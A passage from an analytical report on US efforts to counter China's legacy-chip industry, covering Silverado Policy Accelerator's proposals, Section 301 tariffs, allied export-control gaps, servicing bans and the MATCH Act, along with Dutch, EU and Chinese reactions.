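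Silverado's best evidence that Beijing would use such leverage comes from critical minerals. In August 2023, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. Rhodium Group found that by the following spring, China's exports were recovering for most countries but remained at zero for the United States and the Netherlands and low for Japan. Those three countries led the chip controls. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. According to the US intelligence assessment that Stewart quotes, the ban was a response to US controls on advanced chips and equipment.

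The minerals case shows that Beijing is willing to retaliate in this way. It is weaker evidence that Beijing could do so with chips, because China dominates the refining of these metals but makes only about a third of the world's older chips. Silverado's argument is mainly about the future, and its strongest point is about timing. A fab takes years to build, so if the United States waited until its dependence was obvious, it would have few alternatives.

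### The Section 301 case

The US government has accepted most of Silverado's argument. The US Trade Representative's *Notice of Action* (2025), dated 23 December, concluded that China's targeting of the semiconductor industry for dominance is "unreasonable" and burdens US commerce, which meets the legal test for a response under Section 301. The office found that the Chinese state directs its chip companies, displaces foreign ones and creates dependencies it can exploit. It counted more than 100 Chinese industrial plans for the sector over 25 years. The most recent published targets were 56 percent of sales abroad and 80 percent at home.

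The notice relies on these plans and on China's past conduct, so it supports Silverado's account of what China intends. It does not help resolve the disputed numbers, because it contains no estimate of spare capacity, price gaps or lost sales.

USTR also delayed the penalty by setting an additional tariff on Chinese semiconductors at zero until 23 June 2027, when it will rise to a rate that USTR must announce at least 30 days beforehand. The increase will be added to an existing 50 percent tariff. JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* points out that because the rate is undecided, President Trump can use it as a concession in talks with Beijing. Those talks are continuing, and The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) reported in September that the two governments had extended their trade truce by two months beyond 10 November.

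A 2026 note by the law firm Steptoe still lists the chip tariff for June 2027. On 25 November 2026, USTR proposed tariffs on 14 economies in a separate case about excess manufacturing capacity in general. According to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026), most Chinese goods would face a rate of up to 20 percent, but none of these tariffs is in effect yet, and requests to speak at the hearings are due by 5 January 2027.

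## Gaps in allied controls and Silverado's proposals to close them

The Section 301 tariffs would apply to chips that Chinese fabs have already made. Silverado also wants to slow the growth of those fabs by restricting more of the equipment they buy. The United States needs Japan and the Netherlands to cooperate on those restrictions.

### Coverage, timing and upkeep

Existing controls have gaps in coverage, timing and upkeep, and Silverado focuses mostly on coverage. The three governments restrict advanced equipment but let companies sell China most of what it needs to make foundational chips. Stewart told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in June 2025 that China can therefore import "as much SME as it wants" for that purpose.

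Japan's restrictions took effect about nine months after the October 2022 US rule, and the Dutch ones about eleven months after. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes this timing gap as part of a pattern in which Washington adopts stricter controls first and gives its allies time to follow. Any new US rule could reopen the gap. Silverado's proposals call for alignment with allies but don't treat the delay as a separate problem.

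One gap in allied controls is the servicing of machines already in China. According to ChinaTalk, Japan and the Netherlands let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs even if those companies could no longer sell the same machine there. Tokyo Electron and ASML can therefore maintain tools in fabs known to make advanced chips, while the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA cannot. Stewart identifies part of this problem and wants controls on parts and components, but she does not mention the difference between American and allied servicing rules.

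### Why the United States can't do it alone

Stewart argues that if Washington restricted only American equipment for foundational chips, it would cede the market to Japanese and Dutch competitors. For example, if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped Lam Research from selling an etching machine to a Chinese fab that makes 40-nanometre chips for cars, the fab could buy a similar machine from Tokyo Electron. China would lose little, while Lam would lose the sale and years of income from parts and maintenance.

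The argument is strongest for etching and deposition, where American and Japanese companies compete directly. No American company makes commercially viable lithography machines, so there are no American sales to lose, and Washington's only leverage there is over the American technology inside other countries' machines.

In *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, his April testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Alperovitch (2026) also argues that US controls are not enough, because only 9 percent of China's equipment imports came from the United States in 2025, according to Silverado's customs data. That figure understates American leverage because American companies also supply China from Southeast Asia, but he is right that Washington needs its allies.

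### From agreement with allies to pressure on them

In 2023 Silverado's *Foundational Fabs* proposed that the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and other allies agree to control equipment for foundational chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Think Tank Calls for Multilateral Export Controls Over Low-Level Chip Tools*. Under the plan, Washington would offer to work with allied chip companies on projects in the United States and elsewhere, partly with money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip production. Governments would also help equipment exporters find new markets. *Foundational Fabs* stressed that the controls could not be unilateral.

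By June 2025 Silverado was willing to consider forcing its allies' hand. Stewart offered three options:

- **Wider controls.** BIS would restrict more equipment, especially for foundational chips, along with the parts and tools that keep it running. Washington would offer allies incentives such as lower tariffs on some of their exports. If they still refused, it could use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to block their companies' sales.
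- **A temporary power to block exports.** Congress would let the Commerce Department stop exports to China of American equipment or technology, even if it was widely available, when China was importing it to dominate part of a supply chain and would probably use that position against the United States. The power would cover the sectors in Made in China 2025, Beijing's industrial plan.
- **Priority for allied buyers.** Toolmakers that received federal funding or tax credits would have to serve US and allied customers before Chinese ones.

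Stewart does not explain why the FDPR had become acceptable. One possible reason is that BIS had applied it to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, so using it for older equipment would extend an existing policy.

The incentives changed too. Help in finding new markets would compensate the toolmakers that lost Chinese customers, but lower tariffs would benefit whichever exporters Washington chose, perhaps carmakers, and might not help Tokyo Electron. Toolmakers fund research from their sales, so a large loss of revenue could slow the development of the next generation of machines. Growing demand outside China reduces this risk, but much of that demand comes from AI chips, so it would do less for companies that mainly sell tools for making older chips.

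Stewart acknowledges that the temporary power would need allied cooperation. Without it, a Chinese buyer could order from Japan or wait for the restriction to expire. The priority rule would be easier to introduce because it bans nothing, but it would matter only when toolmakers had more orders than they could fill. It also wouldn't bind foreign companies that took no American subsidies.

In February 2026 Silverado Policy Accelerator tied its proposals to a government finding under Section 232, the law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department had investigated imports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment and found that they threatened national security. Silverado wanted the administration to respond with measures such as tariffs on Chinese chips inside other products and export controls on equipment, and to involve allies as far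 as possible. The finding gives the administration a reason for new export controls, but because Section 232 covers imports, the legal power would presumably have to come from export control law.

### Tariffs, tracing and investment

Silverado's other measures would make Chinese chips less attractive to buyers and American production more attractive to investors. The most important is a component tariff. Direct chip imports from China are small by value, so Stewart argues that a tariff on them alone would achieve little. A component tariff would also apply to the value of the chips inside an imported product, based on where those chips were fabricated. If a $200 router assembled in Vietnam contained $10 of Chinese chips, a 50 percent component tariff would add $5 in duty.

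Stewart also suggests taxing chips from other countries if China could disrupt their supply. Otherwise, she says, buyers would probably switch to chips from elsewhere in Asia instead of American ones. The tax would make the policy much broader than a response to Chinese subsidies, and it could penalise allies whose help Silverado wants on equipment.

Products with American chips would get a tariff discount. In Stewart's example, a $100 product contains $10 of American chips, and customs officials subtract four times that amount from its taxable value. A 10 percent tariff on the remaining $60 is $6 instead of $10.

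Neither the tariff nor the discount would work unless importers knew who made their chips, and Stewart points out that about half of the companies in the BIS survey could not tell whether their products contained chips from foundries based in China. Silverado therefore proposes "Know Your Chip" legislation, which would require importers to find out where the chips in their products were designed and fabricated. Stewart compares it to the rules for tracing imported seafood. Tracing chips would probably be harder, since a single car contains so many, but she wants to phase in the requirement, starting with the riskiest products.

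When Silverado published its 2023 report, the Treasury was preparing restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology. In the report, Silverado asked the department to deter investment in foundational chips as well, or at least to make investors report it.

Stewart's 2025 testimony added two proposals to help American producers. The first was for Congress to extend the tax credit for chip factories by at least ten years, because a factory costs 37 to 50 percent more to build in the United States than in major chipmaking countries such as China. The second was for Congress to revive Section 421, a law that allowed tariffs on sudden surges of Chinese imports until it expired in 2013. Under the new version, officials would monitor Chinese production and capacity so they could act before a surge did damage.

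### How a ban on parts and servicing would slow a fab

According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time engineers at their customers' fabs to calibrate the machines, do preventive maintenance and replace worn parts. One such part is the excimer laser that produces the light in a deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine. An ASML engineer typically replaces it with one from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from the Japanese company Gigaphoton.

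A lithography machine can't print anything without a working laser. Every layer of a chip goes through lithography, so a fab that relied on ten of these machines and lost one would lose about a tenth of its output, even if all its other equipment still worked. The fab could take parts from one machine to keep the rest running, but each such repair would use up some capacity. Poor calibration would misalign the layers, which would lead to more defective chips.

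Estimates of the speed of this decline vary. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the most advanced tools would stop working within a year. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports a ban, says the ban could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete "within a few years".

ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would stop production. Most of the engineers who service these machines in China are Chinese, and many work for subcontractors. If ASML withdrew, Chinese fabs could hire them directly, though they might lack the specialists whom ASML sends from the Netherlands. Parts would be harder to replace, but unauthorised suppliers already sell copies, and the Chinese company Beijing RSLaser makes light sources. It is also unclear whether a ban on ASML's services would stop Gigaphoton from delivering a laser. Fabs that expected a ban could stockpile parts, much as they seem to have hurried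 to receive machines in late 2023.

The ban could also help Chinese toolmakers. ASML has made this objection repeatedly, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a report based on DIGITIMES. ChinaTalk finds the objection more convincing for etching and deposition, where Chinese machines already meet or nearly meet the standard for advanced chips, than for lithography, where China has no good substitute for ASML.

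The usual reply is that China was trying to replace foreign equipment long before the controls, and that its toolmakers have gained market share even though most equipment for older chips remained available. So continued sales would not stop China from developing its own machines. But a ban would still give Chinese toolmakers income and experience from customers who currently prefer foreign equipment.

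China's ability to replace foreign tools with its own is a bigger problem for Silverado's plan than for a ban limited to advanced lithography, because foundational fabs need less sophisticated tools, which Chinese companies are better able to supply. A broad ban might slow those fabs for a few years but leave China with a stronger equipment industry. Stewart claims only that controls would "inhibit or at least delay" China's expansion. Whether the delay would be worthwhile depends on how much capacity the United States and its allies built in the meantime, so Silverado's case for equipment controls relies heavily on its proposals for domestic production.

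### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a narrower plan. In April 2026, Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim announced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, with a companion bill from Representative Michael Baumgartner. Their summary, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), focuses on "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot make, such as immersion DUV machines.

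| | Silverado's proposals | MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment restricted across China | Tools for foundational as well as advanced chips | Chokepoint tools, including immersion DUV machines |
| Particular companies | No separate list | Broader restrictions on the fabs of named Chinese chipmakers |
| Upkeep | Controls on parts, components and maintenance tools | Restrictions on servicing |
| Allies that don't cooperate | Incentives first, then possibly the FDPR | 150 days to align, then the FDPR |

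The bill would ban sales of chokepoint tools to any fab in China except those that American or allied companies control. This would stop Chinese companies from using subsidiaries or front companies to get round restrictions on particular buyers. As introduced, the bill also accepts other controls with "the same practical effect", so allies would not have to copy American law word for word.

The provision on named companies could partly close the coverage gap. According to the sponsors' April summary, the bill would restrict all items under US export jurisdiction that go to any fab run by SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT or YMTC. SMIC and Hua Hong make many older chips, so the bill would affect much of the production that worries Silverado. But ChinaTalk names only SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, along with all advanced fabs, so not every version may cover Hua Hong's older fabs. Other Chinese makers of older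 chips could still buy ordinary etching and deposition tools.

Alperovitch, Silverado's chairman, endorsed the bill under his Silverado title in the sponsors' summary, and two weeks later he told the House committee that he was "glad to support it". Stewart was more cautious. She told NBC News, in remarks reproduced in Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Silverado In-the-News*, that cooperation with allies should always come first and that "backstopping tools" should exist but be a last resort. Her position is consistent with her 2025 proposals and with the bill's 150-day deadline.

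In the same testimony, Alperovitch asked Congress to extend controls to DUV lithography "as well", although the bill already covers immersion DUV machines. He may have wanted to include the simpler DUV machines that print older chips, but his example was Huawei's 7-nanometre chips, which supports controls on advanced production. For foundational chips, he recommended component tariffs and an early-warning system for overcapacity, and did not specifically ask for equipment controls.

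### Where the bill stands

The bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved a version on 22 April. By July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) had reported that senators planned to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include it on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The final text had not appeared by the next day, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

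Faisal also reports that negotiators replaced a planned ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement that ASML get US permission. A June amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would similarly ask allies to require only a licence for servicing, but to presume refusal when companies applied to export equipment to key Chinese fabs. If the final text follows this approach, the effect on servicing will depend on how many licences officials grant. An administration that wanted good relations with Beijing could let most of it continue.

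### Allies, ASML and Beijing

The Dutch government opposes the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), and Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. Both objected to applying American law outside the United States. People's Daily is a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute, but EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) also reports Dutch resistance.

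Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays POLITICO's reporting. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls must be agreed among allies, "not imposed", and that European controls have no leakage. The leakage claim may be true of illegal shipments, but the bill's supporters are mainly concerned about legal sales and servicing, which better enforcement of existing European rules would not stop.

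Japan's position is less clear, although it was China's largest equipment supplier in 2023. The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) says in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same pressure as ASML, but does not report any response from the Japanese government.

ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year. 葉 reports a JPMorgan estimate that the bill would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, which suggests that the company would keep some Chinese sales or find other buyers. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's German supplier Zeiss warned that the burden would fall disproportionately on European companies. The industry association SEMI asks for coordination with allies in its 2026 policy priorities, and both sides of this dispute say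 they want it.

ChinaTalk compares the MATCH Act with the Reagan administration's 1982 attempt to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Washington ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to halt work, European governments told companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act is less likely to cause a similar rift with allies, because it follows years of negotiation and threatens particular companies' profits, whereas European leaders saw the pipeline as important to their energy security. Despite these differences, a Dutch government that felt coerced could cooperate less on enforcement, and the United States would still need Dutch help to know what ASML's engineers were doing in China.

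China could also retaliate, as it did when it restricted exports of gallium and other critical minerals. ChinaTalk suggests that a law passed by Congress might provoke less retaliation than a presidential order, since President Trump could tell Beijing that he had no choice. But the sponsors' summary includes a national security waiver to give negotiations more time, and the softened servicing rules would leave licensing decisions to the administration, so Beijing could still seek concessions from Trump. Silverado argues that waiting would make the threat of retaliation worse, because China would be able to withhold older chips as well as minerals. That is a reason to build other sources of supply soon, but tighter controls could still bring retaliation before those sources were ready.
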